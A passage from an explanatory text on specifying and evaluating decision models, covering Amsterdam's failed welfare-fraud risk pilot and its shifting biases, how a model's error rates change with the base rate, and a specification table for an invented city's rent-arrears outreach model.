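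When someone in Amsterdam applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to pass the application to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted a model to make the caseworker's decision instead, flagging fewer people and finding errors in a larger share of those it flagged. The city estimated that this could save 2.4 million euros a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

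The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a readable type of model similar to the one the pneumonia researchers had used.

Although the model did not use nationality, its first version was biased. In tests on past cases, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. The city had decided that the burden of wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups, so it reweighted the training cases, and the gap largely closed in further tests.

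In 2023 the city ran the model on new applications and compared it with its caseworkers. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at picking out the right ones, so it missed both aims. The bias had also changed direction, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The journalists' own analysis found that it also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a bias the city had not checked for.

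One likely cause is the difference between the training cases and the new applications. The city had labels only for people its staff had chosen to investigate, but the model had to score everyone who applied. Balancing errors among the investigated people with new weights did not guarantee the same balance among new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because errors in small groups vary a lot between samples.

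The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about half a million euros. That decision was easier because the city had stated what the model should achieve and had measured its caseworkers by the same standard. If it had reported only how many errors the model found, the pilot could have looked like a success.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates, which advises the city, opposed the project from the start because it objected to treating applicants as potential fraudsters. The pilot could not settle this more basic disagreement, and a more accurate model would not have settled it either.

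### What the paperwork cannot settle

An organisation can document its question accurately even when the question is a poor one. The maker of the care-management algorithm could have given "Which patients will cost the most next year?" as its question of interest, described its data truthfully and passed every test of accuracy. A reviewer could have spotted the mistake only if the document also recorded that hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients. The same is true of the DOGE staff's question about grants, which they kept word for word in a standard prompt.

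Approval of one use also says little about the next, even when the model and the action stay the same. Suppose Drug A's model identifies 90% of the people who will have the reaction and correctly rates 60% of the others as low-risk. If a share p of all participants would have the reaction, the rate among those sent home is

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.6(1 − p))

In a trial where 2% of participants would have the reaction, the rate among those sent home is about 0.3%. If the company then uses the model for sicker patients, 10% of whom would have the reaction, the rate rises to 1.8%. A limit of 1% would allow the original use but not the new one, although the model is just as good at identifying who is at risk.

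### A specification for an invented case

Northbridge, an invented city, rents homes to 30,000 households. Each month, about 600 tenants fall two weeks behind with their rent, and the city's debt advisers have time to phone 100 of them. Last year, they chose whom to call by lottery. The city is now considering a model.

| Item | Northbridge's answer |
|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer tenants lose their homes because of unpaid rent |
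| Decision | Which 100 of the 600 tenants should advisers phone each month? |
| Options without a model | Keep the lottery, or phone the tenants who owe the most |
| Cases covered | Every city tenant who falls two weeks behind |
| Construct | Danger of losing the home if nobody helps |
| Target variable | Owes at least eight weeks' rent six months later |
| Known gaps | Tenants who borrow to pay the rent will look safe |
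| Rejected target | Eviction claims, because city staff decide when to file them |
| Estimand | E[Y(0) \| X], the chance of reaching the target without a call |
| Training records | Last year's 6,000 cases without a call; the lottery makes them comparable with the 1,200 cases that got one |
| Evidence that calls help | 25% of cases without a call reached the target, compared with 20% of those with one; the effect on high-risk tenants is unknown |
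| Intended use | Advisers phone the 100 tenants with the highest scores and may replace up to ten names |
| Forbidden uses | Eviction cases and decisions about benefits |
| Cost of mistakes | An unnecessary call wastes 20 minutes; a missed tenant may lose a home |
| Tests before use | The score also predicts eviction claims, and removes more of the uncertainty about the target than about whether a tenant is under 25; staff check errors separately for disabled tenants and families with children |
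| Pilot | For six months, advisers phone a random 100 of the 200 highest-scoring tenants each month |
| Rule for stopping | Return to the lottery unless calls reduce the target by more than 5 points in this group |
| Changes that require a new review | Any change to the action, the tenants covered, the target, the data or the order of checks |
| Person responsible | Head of housing advice |

The pilot would compare 600 tenants who got a call with 600 who did not. If about half of those without a call reached the target, the estimated effect could be wrong by nearly 6 points in either direction. Northbridge should therefore decide in advance how much longer to run the pilot if the result is close to 5 points.
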